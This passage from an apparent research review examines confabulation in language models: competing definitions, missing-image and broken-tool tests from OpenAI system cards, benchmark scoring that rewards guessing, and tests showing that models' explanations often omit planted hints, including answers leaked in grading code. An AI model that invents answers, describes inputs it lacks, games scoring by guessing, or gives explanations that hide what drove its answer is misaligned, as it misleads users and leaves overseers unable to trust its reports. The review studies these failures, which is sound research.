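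For the largest models, missing knowledge may explain few errors of any kind. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) gave models the Wikipedia text leading up to a fact and checked whether they could supply the fact. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro could do so for 95% to 98% of 2,150 facts. But without reasoning, they could not reliably answer ordinary questions about roughly a quarter to a third of the facts, and even with reasoning they failed on 11% to 12%. Given the same text, the smaller Gemma 3 27B could not supply 23% of the facts, and the 1B version could not supply 85%. Missing knowledge is therefore a more plausible explanation for errors in the models Kim and colleagues tested than in frontier models, at least for facts on Wikipedia.

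### Where the two definitions disagree

The 2024 definition, from Farquhar and colleagues, requires a confabulation to be both wrong and arbitrary. Yarin Gal co-wrote both that paper and the 2026 one, but the newer paper doesn't cite the older. The table compares how five hard cases would be classified under the two papers' definitions, assuming the model never expresses uncertainty.

| Case | Wrong and arbitrary (2024) | Wrong under every rephrasing (2026) |
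|---|---|---|
| Right on some samples only | Confabulation | Semantic illusion |
| Answers vary but are never right | Confabulation | Confabulation |
| One stable wrong answer, however phrased | Not a confabulation | Confabulation |
| Fact newer than the training data | Confabulation only if the answers vary | Confabulation, barring a lucky guess |
| Moses question, always answered "two" | Not a confabulation | Confabulation, unless an equivalent phrasing brings out the mistake |

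The two definitions give opposite labels to answers that are sometimes right, and also to answers that are always the same. Farquhar and colleagues' example of confabulation, a model that sometimes names the correct target of sotorasib and sometimes a wrong one, is a semantic illusion under the 2026 definition.

Definitions of confabulation differ on answers that were true until the facts changed. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, asked Llama 2 who coached Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, and it named Thomas Tuchel, a former coach. For the Croatian club NK Lokomotiva, it gave a name that matched no coach on record. Under Kim and colleagues' rule, both errors would count as confabulations if they survived every rephrasing. Elbadry and colleagues use the word only for the name that matches no record, which is a third meaning. By their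 rule, Kopelman's patient C was not confabulating when he said that Nixon was President, although clinicians regard him as a typical case. The two kinds of error do seem to differ inside the model, since a classifier using its internal state distinguished outdated answers from unrecorded ones with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.99 across six models. Methods based on uncertainty or consistency were close to chance at detecting that a fact had changed, with AUROCs of 0.49 to 0.56.

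The Moses question fits the 2026 definition poorly, even though it inspired the term "semantic illusion". A model may know who built the ark, but "Who built the ark?" is a different question, and any faithful paraphrase of the Moses question keeps its false premise. If the model answers "two" to every paraphrase, the error is a confabulation under the definition. If the model objects that the man was Noah, the label depends on the grader. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of whether models decline unanswerable questions, counts correcting a false premise as abstaining, which would make the objection expressed uncertainty and not a semantic illusion.

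In *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022), a version of GPT-3 accepted the false premise in 72% of trick questions, such as which artist designed the Sagrada Familia in Madrid (it is in Barcelona). The way a question is framed still affects newer models. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) reports that Qwen 3 32B, with reasoning on, responded accurately to 79% of false claims when the question didn't presuppose them, but to only 53% when it presupposed them most strongly.

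These disagreements make it easy to misread one study in light of another. Semantic entropy can be good at detecting confabulations in the 2024 sense and still miss those in the 2026 sense. Since varying errors become rarer as models grow and stable ones don't, larger models could appear to confabulate much less under the 2024 definition but hardly less under the 2026 one. A developer who reads that confabulations need outside knowledge, and then looks up every answer with high semantic entropy, will run many searches where rewording the question might have been enough. Even studies that share the 2026 definition are comparable only if their test conditions are similar, since one extra instruction cut the rate from 36% to 4%.

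In one of Simhi and colleagues' examples, Llama 3.1 8B correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when the prompt asked for entirely factual answers. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) studies errors of this kind in which the model is also highly certain of the wrong answer. Under the 2026 rule, they are semantic illusions rather than confabulations, because another prompt brings out the right answer. Farquhar and colleagues' definition could arguably include them, since the wording of an instruction is as irrelevant to Greenland's national animal as a random seed. But semantic entropy resamples answers to a single prompt, so it would miss the error if the model said "Arctic fox" every time.

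## Measuring how a wrong answer is told, and asking questions with nothing to know

Semantic entropy and re-elicitation both depend on asking a question many times and comparing the answers. Clinicians pay attention to how a patient tells a false story, and some researchers have tried to do the same with a single answer from a model. Others ask questions whose answers no model could know, so any specific answer must be invented.

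### Confident, elaborate and wrong

*The Character of Confabulation* (2026), a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, turns Kopelman's 1987 account of confabulating patients into three measurements:

- *Token entropy* stands in for confident delivery. It is the entropy of the probabilities from which the model picks each token, so unlike semantic entropy it needs only one answer and measures uncertainty about words, not meanings.
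- The *elaboration ratio* stands in for the storytelling around an answer.
- The *confidence gap* is the difference between the confidence a model reports and its actual confidence. It stands in for a patient's failure to notice their own errors.

These measurements sort responses into six categories, two of which use Kopelman's terms. Confident, elaborate inventions count as spontaneous confabulation, and briefer wrong answers count as provoked confabulation.

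The experiment used 200 responses to trivia questions, all from one small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. With reasoning on, the model attempted every question, got 17% right and confabulated on 66% (29% spontaneous and 37% provoked). With reasoning off, it refused 69% and got 3% right. A test that counts only correct answers would show a 14-point gain from reasoning but not the shift from refusing questions to making up answers.

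This is a good argument for reporting refusals and errors separately, but we can infer little about other models from the percentages. A model with 1.5 billion weights knows very little trivia, so it has to either refuse most questions or invent answers. If half the responses came from each setting, the 66% has a margin of about nine points either way from sampling error alone. The automatic categories agreed fairly well with hand labels (a kappa of 0.71), but the comparison used only 50 examples, so the true kappa could easily be 0.6 or 0.8.

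The word "spontaneous" is a bigger problem, because every response in this experiment answered a trivia question, so by Kopelman's definition all the confabulations were provoked. The categories capture only how spontaneous confabulators talk, so "elaborate" and "brief" might be clearer names.

An earlier study treated the storytelling as something valuable. Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation* (unrelated to the 1995 chapter of that name), define confabulation as an impulse to turn incomplete information into a consistent story. They trained a classifier to recognise stories on Reddit and used the probability it gave as a "narrativity" score. They then scored replies from three sets of dialogues:

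| Dialogues | Who wrote the hallucinated replies | Mean score, hallucinated | Mean score, truthful |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | People | 0.620 | 0.518 |
| BEGIN | People and older models | 0.658 | 0.561 |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT | 0.655 | 0.638 |

Hallucinated replies scored higher in all three sets, but in HaluEval the difference was only about a tenth of a standard deviation. HaluEval's creators also asked ChatGPT to write the false replies, and Marín (2026) argues in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs* that such text carries traces of the instruction. The study is therefore decent evidence that people's unsupported remarks sound like stories, but weak evidence that models' do. Sui and colleagues also found that more story-like replies tended to be more coherent, but the relationship was very weak (a pseudo-R² of 0.004, where 0 means narrativity has no predictive value).

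An error that looks just like the right answer can't be detected from its form. For example, Marín notes that "Sydney" and "Canberra" have nearly the same embedding as answers to what the capital of Australia is, because embeddings reflect which words appear in similar contexts, not which statements are true. Marín therefore uses "confabulation" only for answers that go outside the vocabulary of a sound answer, such as those with invented institutions or mechanisms.

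To get more natural examples, Marín had one non-expert answer 212 questions from memory. When asked how the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9 works, this person described a way of correcting protein folding, and words like "chaperones" showed that the answer was false. A false description of the rules for an American retirement account was much harder to detect because it used the same financial terms as a true one.

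### What human raters can add

People can judge both whether an answer is true and how it sounds, but they don't always agree. In *Human Annotation and Evaluation of Confabulations in Large Language Models*, Česnik, Kapelj and Vidmar had three cognitive science students at the University of Ljubljana label 608 responses from Llama 3.1 8B. The students judged 359 (59%) confabulatory. The intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and about 0 when their ratings are unrelated, was 0.605 for a single rater and 0.821 for the average of all three.

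The researchers designed the prompts to make the model confabulate, for example by including false presuppositions or demanding precise details, so the 59% doesn't estimate how often it confabulates in normal use. The responses also averaged 564 tokens, which gave each one many chances to include something false. The agreement figures are more useful. They suggest that one person's label is too noisy to settle a borderline case, and that averaging three people's labels helps a lot.

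Replacing the raters with a language model may not help. For *ReFACT*, Wang, Preiß and colleagues (2025) had a model plant plausible errors in answers from Reddit's AskScience forum, such as changing "DNA" to "RNA". People checked the results, and the 1,001 examples that passed became the test. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, judged single answers correctly 67% of the time. When it saw the true and false versions together, it told them apart only 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. These scores measure how well a model detects confabulations, not how often it produces them. But many studies use models as judges, so the confabulation rates they report depend on how well those models detect errors.

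### Taking away the thing the question is about

All these methods require someone to establish that an answer is wrong, and the re-elicitation test also depends on whether the model had learned the right one. Researchers can avoid both problems by asking about something they haven't supplied. If a user asks for the highest value on a chart but attaches no chart, the model's weights contain no information about which chart the user meant. Any specific number in the reply is therefore invented, even if it happens to be right, so researchers can identify the confabulation from a single reply.

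OpenAI ran this test for its GPT-5 system card (2025), a report on the model's safety. It removed all the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts from scientific papers. In a related test, the model had to look something up online, but its browsing tool didn't work. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, repeated both tests and split the chart questions by how strictly they specified the answer's format. All the models in the table are reasoning models.

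| Model | Source | Answered despite missing image | Failed broken-browser test |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | GPT-5 card | 87% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 card | 9% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 update | 34.3% strict, 34.1% lenient | 9.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 update | 88.8% strict, 54% lenient | 9.1% |

The image figures in the two reports are not directly comparable. The GPT-5 card counts replies that a grader classed as deceptive, while the update counts any attempt at an answer. The rise from 9% to 34% may therefore be partly due to this change in what is counted.

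The fall from 87% to 9% was on a kind of task that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to handle. OpenAI had given it tasks with missing inputs and broken tools, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. The improvement was much smaller on AbstentionBench, which covers a wider range of unanswerable questions. GPT-5 abstained on 53% of the questions where it should have, compared with 44% for o3.

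GPT-5.2 then did much worse than GPT-5.1 on missing images. OpenAI attributed this partly to strict instructions such as "Only output an integer", which the model followed instead of saying that the image was missing. But the rate also rose from 34% to 54% when the format was lenient, so strict formats can't fully explain the increase.

Missing-image scores also don't seem to predict much else. GPT-5.2 was no worse than GPT-5.1 with broken tools. The share of replies that OpenAI's monitor flagged as deceptive fell from 7.7% to 1.6% in samples of real ChatGPT conversations. Noticing that an image is missing may be a different skill from noticing that you don't know a date, so a model that passes the missing-image test could still invent references.

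OpenAI classes all of this as "deception", meaning that the reply misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. "Confabulation" is probably the wrong word when the model notes in its chain of thought that there is no image and then describes one in its reply, but it fits well when the model also reasons as though the image were there. The GPT-5.2 update counts every attempted answer, so it doesn't separate these cases.

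### A childhood that never happened

A language model has no childhood, so we can tell that any childhood it claims is invented without looking anything up. Chen (2026), in *Pole-Anchored Measurement of Relational Positioning*, gave a reasoning model conversations in which a user describes a personal experience and asks the model to respond in kind. In about 40% of its turns, the model made up a past for itself, including pets, a working-class childhood and a recent breakup.

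The rate depended heavily on the prompt. It was close to zero in conversations where the user sought support from the model but didn't invite it to share anything. It was 22% when the model had only a plain assistant prompt, which suggests that role-play accounts for only some of the 40%. An instruction that ruled out a personal past cut the rate from 39% to 1%, while an unrelated instruction did not. The model could evidently avoid inventing a past when instructed to, so missing information doesn't explain the stories.

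Chen calls this a form of deception, since the user is talking about real experiences and the model is not. But the invented past appeared about as often in the model's reasoning (39%) as in its replies (36%), so there is little sign that the model privately noted the truth and then told the user something else. "Confabulation" therefore seems the better word. A request to respond in kind comes close to asking for a made-up story, though. The 40% also comes from one model on material designed to draw such stories out, so it is not a rate for ordinary conversation.

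### Why a model guesses

"I don't know" would have been a good answer in all these tests. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

Their explanation starts with *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. A model can learn from text what birthdays look like without learning everyone's birthday, so it can produce plausible dates that are wrong even if the text contained no errors. To make this precise, Kalai and colleagues treat the model as a classifier that separates true statements from false ones. Let *V* be the set of valid statements and *E* the set of plausible errors. The classifier calls a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, and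 its test is an even mix of valid statements and randomly chosen errors. They prove that

error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

where the error rate is how often the model generates an error, and δ measures one kind of miscalibration, which pretraining tends to make small. Birthdays follow no pattern, so the classifier does badly on any it hasn't seen. There are also 364 wrong dates for every right one, which makes |*V*|/|*E*| small. The model must therefore often generate wrong birthdays. In a related result, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

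This applies to a model that has only been pretrained. Developers then train it further, partly to make it more truthful, and could in principle teach it to abstain whenever it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring tests discourages this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. For example, a random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring a point, while abstaining has none.

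They propose adding a penalty for wrong answers and stating it in the question. Choose a threshold *t* between 0 and 1, give one point for a correct answer and zero for "I don't know", and take off *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Multiplying by 1 − *t* gives *p*(1 − *t*) − (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* − *t*. Answering therefore beats abstaining exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. A threshold of 0.5 means a penalty of 1 point, 0.75 means 3 points (the 2025 paper misprints this as 2), and 0.9 means 9 points. When *t* is 0 there is no penalty, so guessing beats abstaining whenever the guess has any chance of being right. A model that is 60% sure should answer if the threshold is 0.5 but not if it is 0.75.

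"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviews ten popular benchmarks, nine of which mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a graded scale, but the paper suggests that an honest "I don't know" might still score below a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

OpenAI's blog post on the paper gives an example from SimpleQA:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
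|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-thinking-mini, despite making almost three times as many errors. A penalty of just over 0.04 points per wrong answer would reverse the order. With a penalty of 1 point, o4-mini would score −51 per hundred questions and GPT-5-thinking-mini −4. Even GPT-5-thinking-mini, which abstained more often, would then have scored slightly higher by abstaining on every question, though nobody had told it about a penalty.

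In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested how a simple fix for wrong answers fares under the usual scoring. They had each of four frontier models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) answer all 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice and then judge whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, the first answer stood. If not, the model abstained. This reduced errors in all four models, but it also reduced accuracy because some of the discarded answers were right, so a developer who cared mainly about accuracy would reject the fix.

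Guessing raises a model's expected score on benchmarks that give no credit for abstaining, and the 2025 paper calls its proof of this trivial. It is less certain how much of models' guessing this scoring causes. Developers choose between models and training methods partly by benchmark scores, so the scoring probably does encourage guessing. But GPT-5-thinking-mini abstained on about half of SimpleQA while most major benchmarks still gave no credit for abstaining, so developers can train models to abstain despite this. A better test would be to train the same model with and without a penalty for errors and compare how often each version guesses.

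### A familiar name can switch off "can't answer"

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied what happens inside a model when it answers one question and declines another, which the scoring argument doesn't explain. Working with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, they built a more interpretable copy of parts of the model out of *features*, units that each tend to become active for a recognisable idea, and traced which features strengthened or weakened others. They then changed those features' activity in the real model to see whether its answers changed as predicted.

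When a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model says it can't find a definite record of him. Lindsey and colleagues traced this to a group of "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default whenever a user asks something. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this group further. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppress the group, and the model answers "Basketball". The default seems to come from later training, because the model wrote "Pickleball" when the researchers had it continue the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of".

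Artificially activating the "known answer" features during the Batkin question made the model name a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. Suppressing them during the Jordan question sometimes made the model output words such as "Underspecified".

The same circuit may explain some ordinary confabulations. When a user asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he did not write. It said it couldn't confidently name a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's own authors. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active for Karpathy but not for Batson. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined the Karpathy question too. Recognising his name seems to have weakened the "can't answer" response, although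 the model couldn't correctly name one of his papers.

This differs from the ideal test-taker in the scoring argument, who answers when the chance of being right is high enough. The model is usually more likely to be right about people whose names are more familiar, but it can recognise someone like Karpathy without knowing every detail of his work. If other models work in the same way, they may invent answers especially often about moderately famous people.

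The evidence for the circuit comes from a handful of prompts in one model, and some of the results didn't fit it. Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the Jordan question, and the interventions that did work had to be far stronger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from the cases where it worked.

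## Fabricated explanations and the tests that change the input

A model that credits Andrej Karpathy with someone else's paper has invented a fact about the world. Models also invent reasons for their answers, and can do so even when the answer is correct.

### What makes an explanation fabricated

An explanation is fabricated if the reasons it cites did not produce the answer, even if everything it says about the world is true. Suppose a model diagnoses a man with heart disease and cites his chest pain, which is real and a common symptom of the disease. If the model based the diagnosis entirely on his age, and would have given the same one without the chest pain, the explanation is fabricated.

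If age and chest pain both affected the diagnosis and the model mentions only the chest pain, the explanation is incomplete rather than fabricated. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) calls this a "completeness failure" and gives the example of a model that learned to copy hints in arithmetic problems but rarely mentioned them. Most studies count both incomplete and fabricated explanations as unfaithful, so their figures don't show how often models fabricate explanations.

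*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) points out that an explanation can be plausible, meaning convincing to people, without being faithful. A fabricated explanation is a confabulation if it is plausible and nothing suggests that the model produced it to mislead. The tests below mostly measure faithfulness and don't establish whether the model intended to mislead.

The timing of an explanation also matters. A chain of thought comes before the answer and can help produce it. An explanation that a user requests afterwards can't have influenced the answer, so it is at best a correct report of how the model reached it. But even a chain of thought may not influence the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research in which models kept writing out their reasoning long after they had settled on an answer.

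### Two patients who differ only in age

Researchers can't look up a model's true reasons, so they change the input and see whether the answer changes. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this counterfactual test with two patients whose profiles differ only in age. The model diagnoses heart disease in one but not the other. Age must have made the difference, so a faithful explanation should mention it.

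Suppose the explanation cites only chest pain and an abnormal heart trace. The flipped verdict shows that the explanation left out something important, but the chest pain may have mattered too. To show that the explanation is fabricated, an experimenter would also have to change the chest pain and the heart trace and find that the verdict stayed the same. It is best to change them together as well as separately, because if either were enough for the diagnosis, removing only one would leave the verdict unchanged.

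A model's decision can also change by chance. If a model decides differently on the same profile one time in five, a single change after an edit is weak evidence that the edit caused it, so each version needs several runs. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that changes as small as spacing or punctuation can alter an answer, and that asking a model to explain a decision may change the decision.

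*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes an early version of the test, by Atanasova and colleagues in 2023, in which the experimenter inserts a random adjective before a noun in the question. If the answer changes, the new explanation should include the adjective. If the answer stays the same, the trial provides no evidence about faithfulness.

### Planted hints

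Another approach is to add a hint that points to a particular answer. For example, a researcher might ask a model whether 3! is 3 or 6, then add that the suggested answer is 3. If the model switches to 3, its explanation should mention the suggestion. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues used hints to show that chains of thought often omit what steered the answer. Anthropic ran a similar study on reasoning models in 2025, with six kinds of hint. When the models used a hint, they disclosed this in well under 20% of cases, according to *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026).

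These results may not carry over to harder problems. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* also cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. A hint that gives away the answer makes reasoning unnecessary, so the model can probably leave the hint out of its explanation easily.

Alon, Zimerman and Wolf (2026), in *Faithfulness Serum*, applied the hint test to explanations written after the answer. They asked a model a multiple-choice question, asked it again in a new conversation with a hint such as "A Stanford professor indicates the answer is C", and kept the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer. They then asked the model, "What were the reasons behind your choice?" A second model judged whether the explanation mentioned the hint and relied on it, and people agreed with its judgements about 93% of the time. The table gives the percentage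 of explanations that passed.

| Form of the hint | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone's opinion | 36.1% | 66.3% | 54% | 68% |
| Answer obtained without permission | 8.6% | 14.1% | 26% | 54% |
| Answer in markup around the question | 3.0% | 11.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Answer inside grading code | 2.8% | 14.4% | 14% | 4% |

The figures for GPT-4o and Gemini come from 50 examples per hint, compared with 1,000 for the other two, and all four models are now old. But the differences between hints are large. The models' explanations cited a person's opinion as a reason far more often than a line of markup, although both had changed the answer.

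Each model had answered the same question differently before the hint was added, so any facts from the question cited in its explanation were not enough to produce the new answer. Those facts could still have contributed, so some of these explanations may be incomplete rather than fabricated.

The wording of the question may explain part of the result, because "What were the reasons behind your choice?" can sound like a request to defend the answer. When the researchers asked for the "true reason" and for any hint from outside the question, Llama's rate rose from 8.6% to 48.3% for answers obtained without permission, but only from 3.0% to 7.2% for markup. A leading question like this might also get a model to attribute its answer to a hint that had no effect. The benchmark can't detect that, because it includes only cases where the answer changed.

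How often Llama credited the hint also depended on who gave it. Llama credited a Stanford professor in 21.2% of explanations and a taxi driver in 2.3%, even though it had switched to the suggested answer every time. It followed the taxi driver less often, and Alon and colleagues needed 2,627 questions to collect 1,000 switches, compared with 1,327 for the professor. But that can't explain the gap in credit, because they measured it only on the switches. Similarly, in Maier's experiment with the hanging cords, people credited the hint that sounded like a good reason rather than the one that had helped.

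### Removing what supposedly mattered

If a model names the words that led to its answer, an experimenter can test that explanation by deleting them. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, asked models to judge whether a film review was positive and to list the words without which its sentiment would be impossible to determine. They blanked out those words and asked again in a new conversation, allowing "unknown" as an answer. If the model could still classify the review, the words it had listed were not essential.

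They also tried this on three other tasks, with models that are now several generations old. The results varied too much for a general verdict. Llama 2 70B did well at naming the important words in two of the four tasks, but not in film reviews, where the much smaller Mistral 7B did best. A failure in this test is also hard to interpret. If a review contains ten words of praise and the model lists five, those five may have influenced its answer even though the other five alone would produce the same one.

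Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, deal with this by measuring two things for each factor. Its *necessity* is how often the answer changes when they change only that factor. Its *sufficiency* is how often the answer stays the same when they keep that factor and remove the others. In one task, models matched 100 invented clients, each described by 18 facts, to one of 13 financial advisers. In the other, they rated the risk of prompts containing three or four suspicious elements, such as profanity or a request for illegal advice. Each time, the model named the three factors that had influenced it most. The researchers then checked whether any factor it had left out scored higher than the weakest of those three:

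| Task | By necessity | By sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an adviser | 57.6% | 58.1% |
| Rating a prompt's risk | 25.8% | 8.9% |

These are averages over Claude, GPT and Gemini models from 2025 and 2026. The figures for advisers look worse than they are, because the test compares the highest-scoring of 15 omitted factors with the lowest-scoring of three cited ones. Each score also comes from only three trials, so one of the 15 omitted factors may score highly by luck. The three cited factors had an average necessity of 0.584, slightly above the average of 0.561 for the three strongest omitted ones.

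Across all the clients, the facts that models cited most often were also the most necessary to their choices, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Within a single explanation, the order of the three cited factors matched their necessity much less well (0.35). Explanations based on what usually matters in choosing an adviser, with little information about what drove the particular choice, would produce roughly this pattern. More reasoning helped in one respect, as the share of adviser explanations that omitted a more sufficient factor fell from 76% to 40% when GPT-5.4's reasoning effort went from none to high.

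### Editing the stated reason

An experimenter can also change the explanation instead of the question. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) describes a procedure in which the model first answers a question with its own explanation in the prompt. The model then edits the explanation to support a different answer, and answers the question again in a new session with the edited explanation in the prompt. If the answer changes to the one the edited explanation supports, the original explanation counts as faithful.

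This seems too generous. The test shows that the model follows an argument in its prompt, but it might do so even if the argument had nothing to do with its first answer. The test makes more sense for a chain of thought, which was in the model's context when it answered. Even then, Madsen and colleagues warn that if someone changes "2 + 3 = 5" to "2 + 3 = 6", the model may ignore the change as a typing error.

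Models can also propose the edit themselves. Madsen and colleagues describe Llama 2 rejecting a job applicant with a biology degree. When asked for a small change that would reverse its decision, the model replaced the degree with one in computer science, and it accepted the edited CV in a new conversation. Such success may mean little if the edit is large. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found a trade-off between changing the answer and keeping the edit small. With no limit on the size of the edit, models changed the answer trivially, but they did badly at finding the smallest edit that would change it.

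A stricter test changes the input so that a reason the model gave no longer holds. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) gave small open models a question and short profiles of several possible answers, then asked which one they had ruled out and why. In one case, Llama 3.1 8B rejected a film called *The Hole in the Wall* because its profile did not mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence giving a date of death and asked again from scratch, the model chose that film and cited the new sentence. Adding an irrelevant sentence about Chilean football in the same place did not change its answer.

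About 32% of the models' specific complaints were false because the profile contained the supposedly missing fact. The main experiment used only true complaints. With three models and four options, the missing fact moved the choice to the rejected option in 25 cases where the irrelevant sentence did not, and the reverse happened in 7 cases (odds ratio 3.57, 95% confidence interval 1.54 to 8.26). The difference is only 18 cases out of about 380. With three other models, or with six options, the same comparison was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

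The stated reason might be genuine even if supplying the fact changes nothing, since a rejected option can have other faults. A changed answer does not prove that the reason was genuine either. In Rastogi's strongest result, the *irrelevant* sentence changed the choice more often when it was attached to the rejected option than to one the model had not mentioned, by 36 cases to 9. The rejected option may have been the runner-up, which any disturbance could push into first place. Without the irrelevant sentence as a control, all of these switches would have looked like evidence for the stated reason. The inserted facts also read more naturally than the irrelevant sentences. In the one-third of cases where the two were closest in fluency, the odds ratio fell to 2.00 and was no longer significant.

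### Which inputs should count?

Strange inputs are a problem for all these tests. A model may react to a random adjective or a blanked-out word because the text is odd, and that reaction is weak evidence of how it handles ordinary questions. Mayne and colleagues add that editing medical records one item at a time can produce records that make no medical sense, so they took their comparison cases from real datasets, pairing each profile with another that differed in at most two features. This keeps the cases realistic but limits the test to recorded combinations of features.

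A tester who uses only realistic inputs must still choose their range, and that choice can affect whether an explanation counts as sufficient. Suppose a model diagnoses heart disease in everyone over 50 who has chest pain, and its explanation mentions only the chest pain. On a ward where all the patients are over 50, the explanation is sufficient, because everyone with chest pain gets the same diagnosis. If younger patients arrive, it becomes insufficient, because some people with chest pain get the diagnosis and others don't. Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026), in *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, prove more generally that an explanation can be sufficient for one range of inputs and insufficient for another whenever the model's output can vary among inputs that fit the explanation.

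Their solution is to let the model choose the range. It reads its own explanation and writes other inputs that the explanation would fit, and the researchers check whether its answers to those inputs match its original answer. Explanations were generally insufficient even in what Nguyen and colleagues call a "favorable setting", and larger or more accurate models did little better. This is good evidence that explanations leave things out, but weaker evidence that they are fabricated, because an insufficient explanation may still cite a real cause.

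### Explanations that predict behaviour

Mayne and colleagues' main experiment asks whether explanations are useful for predicting what a model will do. A second model, the predictor, sees a question, the first model's answer and a similar question, and guesses how the first model will answer the similar one. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. If *A*₀ is its accuracy without the explanation and *A*₁ its accuracy with it, the score is

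(*A*₁ − *A*₀) / (1 − *A*₀)

For example, if explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 86%, they remove 6 of the 20 points of error, for a score of 30%. Subtracting *A*₀ matters because a predictor can do well without any explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) found that a language model could reach agreement scores above 0.7 on several datasets when given only a description of the task and the possible labels.

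Mayne and colleagues found scores between 11% and 37% across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics, and explanations from every model helped. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) reports that explanations also helped human participants, though the size of the benefit depended on how the second question was constructed.

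Some explanations did the opposite. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation "highly misleading" if all five of their predictors guessed wrong after reading it. This happened in 15.1% of cases for the tiny Qwen 3 0.6B, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue straight and said the car should not take active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve, which again killed the men.

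A model following a principle of inaction would have kept the car going straight both times, so the stated reason looks fabricated. But each model answered each question only once, so chance could explain a single pair of answers. The 5% to 15% figure is also not an estimate of how many explanations are fabricated, because an explanation that leaves out one important factor can mislead every predictor, and a fabricated one can happen to point to the right answer.

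An explanation can also predict behaviour without describing its cause. If a model refuses loans on the basis of postcode, and people in those postcodes tend to have low incomes, an explanation that cites income will predict most of its decisions. Mayne and colleagues tested for something like this by replacing each explanation with one that a model from a different family had written for the same answer. The substitute's author had no access to how the original model reached its answer, yet its explanations were nearly as useful:

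| Model family | Score with its own explanations | Score with another model's |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |

The researchers emphasise that models' own explanations were more predictive than an outsider's in every family, which they take as evidence of some privileged self-knowledge. The differences seem real, but an outsider who knew only the question and the answer could provide around nine-tenths of the predictive value. Most of what makes these explanations useful could therefore come from general knowledge of how such questions are usually decided. Different models might also decide in similar ways, in which case the outsider's explanation could be largely true of both.

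Training can improve a model's predictions of its own behaviour more than its explanations of it. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used automated experiments to investigate thousands of odd things models did with ordinary prompts, such as a coding error that seemed to come from misleading parameter names. They then trained two Qwen models to predict whether a given edit to the prompt would change their own behaviour. Both became much better at predicting whether removing a planted hint would change their answer, although their training included no hints. Training models to explain their behaviour in their own words gave weaker and mixed results.

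### Eloquent self-criticism

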